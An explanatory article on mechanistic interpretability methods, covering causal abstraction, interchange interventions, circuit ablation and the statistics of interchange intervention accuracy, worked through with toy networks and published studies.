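# Statistical standards for claiming that a neural network implements an algorithm

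## What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers often claim that a network *implements* a particular algorithm, meaning that the steps inside the network correspond to the steps of a procedure that a person could write down. Engineers choose how a network learns, but not which procedure it ends up with, so the claim needs evidence. Researchers test it by changing values inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They can usually run only a small share of the possible experiments, so whether the results justify the claim is partly a statistical question.

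### Networks and algorithms

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the new list on. The numbers a layer produces are its activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

Most language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer as a set of components that read from and write to a shared channel, the residual stream. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. In every layer, several attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to the residual stream, so a researcher can replace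 what a single head adds and let the later layers recompute.

An algorithm here is a causal model, meaning a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of others. Algorithms differ from one another in their intermediate variables, which lie between the input variables and the output variable.

The hierarchical equality task is a convenient example. Given four objects a, b, c and d, the task is to answer whether (a=b) has the same truth value as (c=d). The answer for (A, A, B, B) is True, since both pairs match. It is also True for (A, B, C, D), where neither pair matches, and False for (A, B, C, C). The psychologist David Premack introduced a version in 1983, and researchers have since used it to test for abstract thought in infants and animals. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*,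 some of them doubted that neural networks could generalize on tasks of this kind. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

- P = (a=b)
- Q = (c=d)
- answer = (P=Q)

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a network implements this algorithm if one can match parts of the network with P and Q so that changing a part has the same effect as changing its variable. The formal definition also limits how freely one may redescribe the network before matching.

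Correct answers alone do not establish such a match. Consider a procedure that stores a copy of the first object and leaves everything else to the last step:

- V = a
- answer = ((V=b) = (c=d))

This copying algorithm has no variable P, yet it gives the same answer as the P-and-Q algorithm on every possible input. Testing on new inputs therefore can't distinguish the two, though it rules out some alternatives, such as a memorized table of training examples. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer network that solved the task perfectly on objects absent from its training data, as either algorithm would have.

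### Why finding a value is not enough

Researchers can look for P directly by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. If a probe predicts P accurately, the activations contain information about P. But they may contain it only because they contain a and b, which a flexible enough probe can compare itself.

Even an explicit record of P can be idle. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small circuit with two intermediate variables, D1 and D2. D1 holds the value of (a=b). D2 holds the complete answer, worked out directly from the four inputs, and the output simply copies D2. A probe on D1 would recover P every time, yet overwriting D1 would change nothing. (By redefining the variables, the same authors turn this circuit into the P-and-Q algorithm, so the verdict on it depends on how much redefinition one allows.)

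Trained networks also carry information that their task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task. Probes nevertheless recovered the tense of new sentences with 78–83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well on models trained with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the models' initial pretrained word vectors. Replacing those vectors with random ones cut the accuracy to 60–63%.

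*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in a larger language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers took a probe for truthfulness, split the model's activations into thousands of features, and removed different groups of features while the model labeled statements True or False. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and measured the effect on the other, the difference between the shared and probe-only features shrank to 12% against 8.5%. The probe-only features therefore had some effect on the model's answers, but a feature's weight in the probe was a poor guide to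 the size of its effect.

Only an intervention can reveal such an effect. Intervening means setting an internal value by hand and letting the rest of the computation continue.

### An interchange intervention by hand

In an *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching, the researcher runs the network on a source input and records the activations at the site that supposedly holds a variable. The researcher then runs the network on a base input, replaces the activations at that site with the recorded ones, and observes the new output.

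A network small enough to work through on paper shows the procedure. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each 0 or 1, and its weights follow a design by Geiger, Harding and Icard. The first layer has four neurons:

- h1 = max(0, a−b) and h2 = max(0, b−a)
- h3 = max(0, c−d) and h4 = max(0, d−c)

The neurons h1 and h2 are both zero exactly when a=b, so together they are the site for P. Likewise, h3 and h4 are the site for Q. The later layers compute the score |u−v| − 0.99(u+v), where u = h1+h2 and v = h3+h4, and the network outputs True if the score is zero or less.

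On the base input (0, 0, 0, 1), the four neurons hold (0, 0, 0, 1), so u=0, v=1, the score is 0.01 and the answer is False. This is correct, since only the first pair matches. On the source input (1, 0, 0, 0), h1 and h2 hold (1, 0). Putting these two values into the base run changes the four neurons to (1, 0, 0, 1), so u=1, v=1, the score is −1.98 and the answer becomes True.

The P-and-Q algorithm predicts this change because P is False on the source input, Q is False on the base input, and two equal truth values give True. The copying algorithm also predicts it. With V=1 from the source and b=0 from the base, neither pair matches, so the answer is again True. Distinguishing the two algorithms requires a different source, such as (1, 1, 0, 0).

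| Source input | Values put into h1, h2 | Network's answer | P-and-Q algorithm predicts | Copying algorithm predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0 | True | True | True |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 0 | False | False | True |

The second source has a different first object from the base but the same value of *P*. Intervening on a site that holds *P* should therefore leave the answer unchanged, while intervening on a site that holds a copy of *a* should flip it. How much a researcher can learn from an intervention depends on which inputs they pair.

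For a toy problem, one can try every pairing. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) built a similar network by hand for three shapes, which give 81 possible inputs and 6,561 base-source pairs. Replacing P and Q at once, each from its own source, gives another 531,441 cases. They confirmed in code that the network and the algorithm agreed on all of these cases.

In the trained network of Geiger, Wu and colleagues, no group of neurons they tried lined up well with P or Q. They found the variables only after learning a rotation of the activations. With the best rotation, essentially every interchange intervention gave the result that the P-and-Q algorithm predicted. For the copying algorithm, the figure stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. These scores are the best of three attempts and were measured on the same data used to learn the rotation, so they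 overstate the fit somewhat. They still separate two algorithms that no test of ordinary outputs could distinguish. A network can also answer every ordinary input correctly and still depart from the algorithm under interventions, as the Stanford AI Lab notes in an introduction to the method.

### Circuits, ablation and the IOI task

In larger networks, researchers often begin by asking which components matter for a task. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections hypothesized to carry out the task. Researchers test this hypothesis with *ablation*. They replace the activations outside the circuit with values that carry no information about the task and check whether the network still performs it.

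The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of ending a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) proposes that the language model GPT-2 small does this by identifying the names in the sentence, discarding any name that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. The proposed circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared before, others use that signal to make later heads attend less to "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

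The result of an ablation can depend on the value that replaces the activation. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary, and later layers may depend on a typical value. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They instead replaced activations with their averages over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. These averages kept the information about sentence structure but lost the information about which name repeats.

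"Interpretability in the Wild" measured success by the score the model gives to "Mary" minus the score it gives to "John". The whole model averaged 3.56, and the circuit alone came within 0.46 of that, or 87% of the full performance. This agreement is called faithfulness, and further tests showed how much it can miss. A smaller circuit came even closer, within 0.1. Removing the three heads that normally copy the name lowered the score by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A search for the most damaging sets of heads found some whose removal left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart. A circuit can thus reproduce most of a behavior and still be an incomplete account of how the network produces it.

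IOI has remained a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to GPT-2 small to study the prompts on which the model fails, about a fifth of those in the experiment. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues moved the task to Pythia, a family of open language models, and tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA.

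### The vocabulary of hypothesis testing

Suppose a researcher draws 100 interchange interventions at random for the equality task, and the network's output agrees with the algorithm's prediction in 60 of them, which could be due to chance. If the site has no effect, the output never changes, but it still agrees whenever the algorithm predicts no change, which we assume happens half the time.

The *null hypothesis* is the explanation that the researcher wants to rule out, here that each intervention has a 50% chance of agreeing. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. For 60 or more agreements out of 100, it is about 0.03, the same as for 60 or more heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which also depends on how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand.

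A *confidence interval* is a range of plausible values for the true rate of agreement. In this example, the 95% interval is roughly 50% to 70%. "95%" means that if we drew many samples and computed an interval from each in the same way, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

A *false positive*, or type I error, occurs when a test rejects a true null hypothesis, which leads researchers to claim a mechanism that is not there. A *false negative*, or type II error, occurs when a test fails to reject a false null hypothesis, so researchers miss a real mechanism. Rejecting the null hypothesis only when the p-value is below 0.05 limits false positives to about 5% of the cases in which it is true. At a fixed threshold, a larger sample makes false negatives rarer.

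A larger sample also makes small effects easy to detect. If 5,100 of 10,000 interventions agree, the p-value is about 0.02, and a researcher could reject the hypothesis that the algorithm predicts no better than a coin toss. The algorithm would still be wrong about 49% of the interventions, which is far too many to say that the network implements it.

Even a perfect score does not settle whether a network implements an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues tested their IOI algorithm on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. They still reached 100% agreement by using a sufficiently flexible learned function to match activations with the algorithm's variable. If the null hypothesis is a coin toss, adding interventions can make the p-value for such a result arbitrarily small. This leaves open what a sample of interventions must show to justify the word "implements".

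## Exact and approximate abstraction

A sample of interventions provides evidence about how two causal models, the network and the hypothesized algorithm, are related. Under exact abstraction, the algorithm predicts the effect of every allowed intervention on the network without error. Few simplified models of complex systems meet that standard, so researchers also need to measure how far a network departs from it. The available measures can produce very different values for the same network.

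### Two routes to the same state

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, gave the definition on which later work builds. It starts from a translation function, τ, which turns each complete state of the network (the value of every neuron) into a complete state of the algorithm (the value of every variable). The algorithm is a *τ-abstraction* of the network if, for every input x and every allowed intervention i,

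τ(network(x, i)) = algorithm(x′, i′)

where x′ and i′ are the translated input and intervention. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates first and then runs the algorithm. Every state of the algorithm must also be the translation of some network state, so that the algorithm has no possibilities that the network lacks.

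In the small network of the previous section, τ computes P from h1 and h2, Q from h3 and h4, and the answer from the score. The first intervention in that section set h1 and h2 to (1, 0) on the input (0, 0, 0, 1), and τ translates the network's final state to P=False, Q=False and answer=True. The intervention itself translates to "set P to False", and running the P-and-Q algorithm on the same input with that intervention gives the same three values.

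τ also determines how interventions translate. Setting some neurons restricts the network to a set of possible states. If τ maps these to exactly the states in which certain variables in the algorithm have certain values, the intervention counts as setting those variables to those values. Exact transformation, an earlier definition by Rubenstein and colleagues, let researchers choose how to pair interventions independently of τ, and Beckers and Halpern showed that this is too permissive.

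Their example has two models, each with variables X1 and X2. In the first model X2 copies X1, and in the second X2 has its own separate cause. Suppose a researcher may set only X1 in the first model, and in the second may only set both variables to the same value. Pairing "set X1 to 1" with "set both to 1" makes each model an exact transformation of the other, although X1 affects X2 in only one of them. Deriving the pairing from τ rules this out. More generally, the definition of exact transformation becomes easier to satisfy as the set of allowed interventions shrinks. With no interventions and a single possible input, even two unrelated models can count as exact transformations of each other.

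### Separate groups of neurons for separate variables

*Constructive abstraction* also requires τ to compute each of the algorithm's variables from its own group of neurons. The groups don't overlap, and τ ignores any neurons left over. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applies this definition to neural networks and points out that an alignment therefore determines the whole translation.

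Geiger and colleagues break such a translation into three steps: dropping the ignored neurons, merging each group into one variable, and merging values. In the toy network, h1 and h2 become one variable, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become False.

The copying algorithm, whose variable V stores the first object, can be ruled out without any intervention. Inputs that begin with (0, 0) and (1, 1) both make h1 and h2 zero, but V should be 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Since h3 and h4 do not depend on the first pair, no function of the four neurons can return V.

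The P-and-Q algorithm fits the toy network only if the interventions are restricted. Setting h1 alone to zero does not determine P, because h2 may or may not be zero, so under the rule above it counts as no intervention on the algorithm. Yet on an input with a=1 and b=0, it changes P from False to True. Beckers and Halpern require a constructive abstraction to get every translatable intervention right, so strictly speaking the toy network fails this requirement.

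They discuss a physical case with the same structure. The low-level model contains an object's velocity, height and mass, and the high-level model contains its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass changes both energies but doesn't fix the value of either. They therefore allow only interventions that set all three quantities. Geiger and colleagues likewise test hierarchical equality only with interchange interventions on whole groups. With that restriction, the P-and-Q algorithm matches the toy network exactly.

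Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so that no grouping of neurons matches the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which two neurons hold the values x1 and x2 rotated by 20 degrees, so changing either neuron changes both values. They rotate the activations back and then look for groups among the new coordinates. They also permit nonlinear changes of coordinates, though sufficiently flexible ones can fit a network to almost any algorithm.

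Researchers have only partly settled how much constructive abstraction adds to the weaker definitions. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, apart from minor technical conditions, any abstraction that covers all high-level interventions and every translatable low-level one is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes some such abstractions that are not constructive. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) propose a stricter version, in which each rule of the algorithm must match its own part of the network. They also observe that researchers have not agreed on which definition suits which situation.

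### Worst-case and average error

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) allows the two routes to end in different states and measures the distance between those states. The researcher chooses the distance. The simplest choice, 0-1 distance, is 0 if the states agree and 1 if they differ. The paper combines the distances into an overall error in three main ways. An algorithm is a *τ-α-approximate abstraction* if this error is at most α, and setting α to zero gives the exact relation.

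| Definition | Over inputs | Over interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2, without probabilities | Maximum | Maximum over interventions on the network |
| 4.4, with a distribution over inputs | Average | Maximum over interventions on the network |
| 4.8, with a distribution over interventions as well | Average | Average over the network interventions that carry out the same high-level intervention, then maximum over high-level interventions |

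If d(x, i) is the distance between the two end states for input x and network intervention i, and j is a high-level intervention, the last two definitions are:

- Definition 4.4: error = maxᵢ Σₓ Pr(x) · d(x, i)
- Definition 4.8: error = maxⱼ Σₓ Pr(x) Σᵢ Pr(i | j) · d(x, i)

Definition 4.4 takes the worst case over interventions but not over inputs, and Definition 4.8 still contains a maximum. All three definitions also take a minimum over the ways of pairing the network's inputs with the algorithm's. Interpretability researchers usually fix this pairing in advance, in which case the minimum has no effect.

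Averaging over interventions makes it possible to give little weight to bizarre ways of carrying one out. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F. Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could achieve this, but someone predicting the effect of a thermostat doesn't need to consider that method. The distribution Pr(i | j) gives the probability of each low-level method. For a heater, this distribution depends on the equipment, but in a neural network the researcher sets the activations directly, so choosing the distribution is part of the experimental design.

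Suppose a researcher can make 100 interventions on a network. The algorithm predicts 99 correctly on every input and gets the last one wrong on every input. With 0-1 distance, the error depends on how the researcher combines the results.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Maximum over the 100 interventions (Definition 4.4) | 1 |
| Definition 4.8, if 50 interventions set P to True and 50 set P to False, all equally likely within their group | 0.02 |
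| Plain average, all 100 equally likely | 0.01 |
| Plain average, half the weight on the failing intervention | 0.5 |

If the failing intervention were the only way to set P to False, Definition 4.8 would also give 1. The two plain averages describe the same network and algorithm, so an average error means little unless the researcher also states the intervention distribution.

The gap between average and worst-case error can be far larger. The toy network matches the P-and-Q algorithm on inputs of 0 and 1, but suppose the inputs can be any whole numbers from 0 to 200. If a and b differ by 200 while c and d differ by 1, the score is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, and the network answers False when the right answer is True, since neither pair matches. Including the cases where the two pairs swap differences, the network is wrong on 1,600 of about 1.6 billion inputs. The average error on uniformly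 drawn inputs is about one in a million. The worst-case error is 1, because setting the two sites to these differences produces the wrong answer for every input.

When outputs are numbers, small discrepancies may not matter, so Beckers and colleagues also define a measure of how often the distance reaches some level β, again for the worst intervention.

Correcting the algorithm's rules cannot always remove a small error, even when τ works group by group. Beckers and colleagues describe a chain in which X1 determines X2 and X2 determines X3. The hypothesis groups X1 and X3 into one variable, Y1, and makes X2 the other variable, Y2. Y2 then depends on Y1 through X1, and Y1 depends on Y2 through X3, so no algorithm without loops can match this chain exactly using Y1 and Y2, whatever its rules. The researcher would have to change the grouping.

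### Why zero error can be uninformative

A high-level model with only one possible state has zero error for any network, because every network state translates to that one state and both routes always end there. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, illustrate this with a laboratory that wants to simplify its causal model of smoking and lung cancer. A simpler model of smoking and health has an error of about 0.385, while the one-state model has an error of zero even though it is useless.

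Researchers who test networks usually fix the translation of the output beforehand, which excludes the one-state model, but a milder form of the problem remains. Geiger and colleagues note that a model with only an input variable and an output variable can represent the behavior of any network. Such a model has no intermediate steps that could be wrong, so a low error is more impressive for an algorithm with several intermediate variables than for one with none.

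Zennaro and colleagues therefore also measure *interventional information loss*. The researcher translates a low-level intervention into the high-level model, runs that model, translates the result back down and compares it with the low-level model's own result. The downward translation gives equal probability to all the low-level values that correspond to a given high-level value. The one-state model would therefore give every low-level outcome equal probability, which poorly describes a network that computes something definite. Information loss is never smaller than the ordinary error, called interventional consistency error.

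An algorithm can be useful even if it loses information, because the purpose of an abstraction is to discard details. For example, the P-and-Q algorithm records that a and b differ but not which is larger, so it can't be used to recover whether h1 and h2 held (1, 0) or (0, 1).

Which measure to minimize depends on what the high-level model is for. In a simulation, Zennaro and colleagues fitted one high-level model of smoking and health to minimize consistency error and another to minimize information loss. They first calculated the probability that a smoker's health index equals 1 from the low-level model and from each high-level model, and compared the results. They then replaced part of the low-level model with each high-level model in turn and predicted the probability that a smoker has a car accident.

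| Model fitted to minimize | Health index: low-level and high-level result | Car accident: full model and model with replaced part |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency error | 0.797 and 0.797 | 0.766 and 0.341 |
| Information loss | 0.681 and 0.799 | 0.766 and 0.680 |

The model with perfect agreement on the health index predicted accidents far worse than the other model. By analogy, an algorithm that predicts a network's answers well may still be a poor substitute for part of the network.

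Zennaro and colleagues also prove that zero error on each of two interventions does not guarantee zero error on the two combined. In their counterexample, a hidden variable contributes to the result of each single intervention but not to that of the joint one. Testing P and Q separately therefore does not replace testing them together.

### When the inputs change

An algorithm that fits a network on one set of inputs may not fit it on another, as happened with the toy network when its inputs grew. In causal modeling, the *environment* is the probability distribution of influences from outside the model, which for a network corresponds to the distribution of inputs. An exact transformation has to hold in only one environment, while Beckers and Halpern's stricter "uniform" version has to hold in all of them.

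In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) take a middle course by considering all environments within a chosen radius of the observed data. They measure the radius in Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. They then search for the linear translation whose error, averaged over interventions, is smallest in the worst of these environments. Definition 4.4 instead averages over inputs and takes the worst intervention.

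A larger radius protects against bigger changes but makes the translation more conservative. Felekis and colleagues prove that, for independent samples from distributions without heavy tails, the true environment lies within a certain radius with high probability. With more than two variables, this radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of variables in the larger model. For ten variables, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as much data. Language models have thousands of activations per layer, so this guarantee would be of little practical use for them.

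The researchers tested their method on simulated medical data, battery manufacturing data and images of colored digits, and added noise to the test data. In the linear simulations, an ordinary method did slightly better when there was little or no noise, because the robust method is designed for the worst case. The robust method did better as the noise increased. With every image corrupted, its error was 215 at the radius given by the theorem, compared with 471 for the best competing method and about 22,200 for a version with a radius of zero. On the battery data, its error was 297, compared with 320 for the zero-radius version, a small difference given standard deviations of around 150. None of these experiments tested whether a trained network implements a proposed algorithm, so the benefit for interpretability is still a conjecture.

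### Approximate abstraction in neural networks

Geiger and colleagues bring these choices together in a general definition and apply it to neural networks. The researcher specifies three things:

- a function that compares the two high-level states reached by the two routes
- a probability distribution over interventions
- a statistic, such as the mean, that summarizes the comparisons

Supplying an input also counts as an intervention, so one distribution can cover both the inputs and the changes inside the network. Unlike Definition 4.8, this definition need not include a maximum.

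One of their examples compares ordinary addition with a model that adds only multiples of ten. Suppose the translation replaces the last digit of each number with 0, so that 17 becomes 10 and 25 becomes 20. The simplified model gives 30, while the true sum, 42, translates to 40. The model's answer is 10 too low whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The error is always 0 or 10, and it averages 4.5 over all the pairs.

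An algorithm counts as an η-approximate abstraction if its score passes a cutoff, η. Geiger and colleagues leave the cutoff and the three other choices to the researcher, since the right measure depends on the use. They suggest that some kinds of input may require a perfectly faithful interpretation for safety reasons, while faithfulness matters less for others.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case in which the comparison covers only whether the final outputs agree, and the statistic is the mean. Because it is an average, it can be 99% even if the algorithm fails on every intervention of one particular kind.

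## Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the usual score for a claim that a network implements an algorithm. It is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. How strongly a given IIA supports the claim depends on how often the swaps should change the answer, how well the network performs the task, and which errors the average combines.

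### The measurement

To measure IIA for one variable, a researcher takes six steps:

1. Choose a variable V of the algorithm and a site in the network that supposedly holds it, often after a learned change of coordinates.
2. Draw a base input b and a source input s.
3. Compute the counterfactual answer, which is the algorithm's answer on b when V has its value from s.
4. Run the network on b with the site's activations taken from s.
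5. Score 1 if the network's answer equals the counterfactual answer, and 0 if it doesn't.
6. Repeat for N pairs and average the scores.

As a formula:

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[network(b, site ← s) = algorithm(b, V ← s)]

The sum runs over the pairs, and 1[…] equals 1 when the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) expresses IIA as an expected value over pairs drawn from the intervention distribution.

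The pairs are ordered because exchanging the base and the source gives a different experiment. A thousand inputs therefore give a million pairs, and swapping in two variables from separate sources gives a billion combinations. Researchers usually test a random sample, so the reported IIA is an estimate with a confidence interval.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check in full. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer True only if both are 1. It has two neurons:

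- h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2
- h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2

The network answers True if h1 + h2 exceeds 1. The hypothesis is that h1 holds x1 and h2 holds x2. If the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0) and h1 is swapped, the algorithm has a 1 from the source and a 1 from the base, so it predicts True. The network has 0.45 from the source and 0.5 from the base, which add up to 0.95, so it answers False. The network and the algorithm disagree on 3 of the 16 ordered pairs when h1 is swapped, and on 3 of the 16 when h2 is swapped. The IIA is therefore 26/32, or 81.25%, although the network answers all four ordinary inputs correctly. A single step of further training on such swaps raised the IIA to 100% without changing the answers on ordinary inputs.

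### The score of a site that does nothing

An IIA of 81.25% is only 6.25 percentage points above what an inert site, one whose activations have no effect on the output, would score. Swapping x1 changes the algorithm's answer in only 4 of the 16 pairs, so an inert site would agree with the algorithm on the other 12 and score 75%.

The baseline for hierarchical equality depends on how often P is true. The answer is (P=Q), so changing P always changes the answer. If P is true with probability p and the researcher draws the base and source independently, P differs between them with probability 2p(1−p). An inert site therefore scores 1 − 2p(1−p).

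| How often P is true | Pairs in which the answer should change | IIA of an inert site |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 11% | 20% | 80% |
| 1% | 2% | 98% |

The last row is the case where a researcher draws each object at random from 100 possibilities, so a and b match only 1% of the time. In their study of this task, Geiger and colleagues balanced the data so that both answers were equally common.

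A site can also contain more than P. Swapping an entire layer makes the network give the source's answer, (P=Q) with both values from the source, while the algorithm predicts the answer using P from the source and Q from the base. These answers agree whenever the two inputs have the same Q, so with balanced inputs the whole layer also scores 50%. If the researcher only picks sources that share Q with their base, the layer scores 100%, and the test can't distinguish a site for P from the whole layer.

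When there are many possible answers, the baseline is usually much lower. The Stanford AI Lab uses the example of a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by adding the first two and then the third. If the researcher puts the partial sum from 4+5+6 into a run on 1+3+5, the answer should change from 9 to 14. With numbers drawn uniformly from 1 to 10, an inert site scores only 6.7%, the chance that two random pairs have the same sum.

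A modest percentage can be informative when chance accuracy is low. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They took activations from the model's run on "6+8=" and put them into its run on a question about months. If the model answers such questions by ordinary addition, it should say February, the month that 14 corresponds to. The swap gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, a swap at a site that has no effect on the answer would match the prediction only about one time in 12, though on a balanced yes-or-no task 40% would be worse than guessing.

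### Correcting for the baseline and the ceiling

A rescaled score makes such results easier to compare:

rescaled score = (IIA − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The rescaled score is 0 for a site that does no better than the baseline and 1 for a site that does as well as the network permits. The two-neuron network's score becomes (0.8125 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.25. For hierarchical equality, the best alignment of P and Q with unrotated neurons reached an IIA of 73%, which rescales to 0.46 with a baseline of 50%.

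If a network makes mistakes on the task, the highest IIA one can expect is below 1. Suppose it answers 15% of ordinary inputs wrongly. Even if a swap transfers exactly the right value, the rest of the network still has to compute the answer, and it will probably make mistakes at about the same rate, so one could expect an IIA of at most about 85%.

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) compares four algorithms that Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, might implement when told to say yes only if a price lies between two bounds. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The first algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound, the second checks both bounds separately, the third compares the price with the midpoint of the range, and the fourth stores the range as a single unit. To estimate the baselines, the researchers replaced the learned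 rotation of the activations with a random one.

| Algorithm | Baseline | Highest IIA | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks one or both bounds | about 0.50 | 0.85 or slightly more | about 1 |
| Uses the midpoint or the whole range | about 0.60 | about 0.72 | about 0.48 |

The raw scores differ by 13 points, and the rescaled scores by about half the scale. The two worse algorithms still scored almost halfway between the baseline and the ceiling, so a rescaled score well above zero does not show that an algorithm is right.

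Task accuracy is only an approximate ceiling. Wu and colleagues note that IIA occasionally exceeds it, because a swap can put the model in a better state than its own computation did. IIA can also exceed task accuracy when the test leaves out inputs the model gets wrong. In the study of Llama, IIA for the starting month was above 95% just before a key layer, although the model correctly answered only 82% of the month questions that add at most 12 months.

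Some researchers leave out those inputs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* used only examples that the network classified correctly. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) kept a pair in a multiple-choice task only if the model answered both the base and the source correctly. This raises the ceiling, but the conclusion applies only to inputs the network gets right. The ceiling may still be below 1, since a network can answer two questions correctly and fail on the combination that a swap creates.

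Chang and colleagues also avoid much of the baseline problem by reporting two scores. *Sensitivity* is the IIA on pairs in which the variable changes, and *invariance* is the IIA on pairs in which it stays the same. If the variable changes in a share q of the pairs, then

IIA = q × sensitivity + (1 − q) × invariance

In hierarchical equality, an inert site has a sensitivity of 0% and an invariance of 100%. If P changes in 20% of pairs, an IIA of 90% could come from 90% on both measures, or from 50% sensitivity and 100% invariance, in which case half the swaps that should change the answer fail. Chang and colleagues tested P and Q on 1,000 pairs of each kind. Their method, which matches sites to variables by comparing the effects of swaps, averaged at least 99% on all four sets, as did the older method of learning a rotation. These results are more informative than a single IIA of 99% on a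 sample in which P rarely changes.

### Different failures with the same average

Even with a known baseline and ceiling, an average doesn't show where the failures are. On a balanced yes-or-no task, each of these patterns gives an IIA of 90%:

- Every swap has a 10% chance of failing, whatever the inputs.
- Swaps always work on nine tenths of the base inputs and always fail on the rest.
- Swaps always work on four fifths of the base inputs, and the site is inert on the rest.

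In the third case, the algorithm is uninformative about a fifth of the inputs, because half the swaps there agree by luck. Someone who wants to predict the network's behavior on a particular kind of input needs to know which pattern holds. Reporting IIA separately for different kinds of base and source inputs would help show this.

Averaging over pairs can also understate how well an algorithm describes the network. Suppose an intervention fails exactly when its base or source belongs to a particular 10% of the inputs. The IIA is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, the share of pairs that avoid those inputs, even though the algorithm holds without exception on the other 90% of inputs.

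Scoring P and Q separately can also miss errors that appear only when both are swapped. For example, a network could have a site for P, a site for Q and backup copies of both values elsewhere. It outputs (P=Q), computed from the sites, unless both sites differ from their backups, in which case it outputs the opposite. The sites always match the backups on ordinary inputs, and swapping one variable makes at most one site differ, so the network scores 100% for each variable. If the researcher swaps both from separate sources, both sites differ from their backups a quarter of the time, and the IIA is 75%.

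When Geiger and colleagues tested the P-and-Q algorithm, they sometimes swapped one variable and sometimes both. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* instead tested each variable of a larger algorithm separately, using a simplified version of the algorithm with only that intermediate variable.

Muratore and Mathis point out the related limitation that IIA uses only the algorithm's final answer, never its other variables or its structure. For example, another algorithm could compute P first and compare c with d only in the last step. After any swap of P, it would predict the same answer as the P-and-Q algorithm. The IIA for P is therefore the same for both algorithms, and evidence for Q has to come from swapping Q.

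### Algorithms that hold for only some inputs

If an algorithm fits only partly, a researcher can try to find the inputs on which it holds. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* did this for BERT, a language model trained to judge how the meanings of two sentences relate. The researchers took 1,000 examples and ran all one million ordered swaps at each site they considered. They linked two examples if the swaps between them succeeded in both directions, then looked for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. At least one swap in the group also had to change the answer. This condition excludes a completely inert site but allows a group in which most swaps test nothing. The researchers found a substantial group in BERT for almost every variable, and much smaller groups in an LSTM, a weaker network that got 46% of the task right, compared with 88% for BERT.

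*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) considers this standard too rigid, since a single failed swap keeps two examples out of the same group. It also finds ordinary averages hard to interpret, because if 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm might be mostly right or completely misleading.

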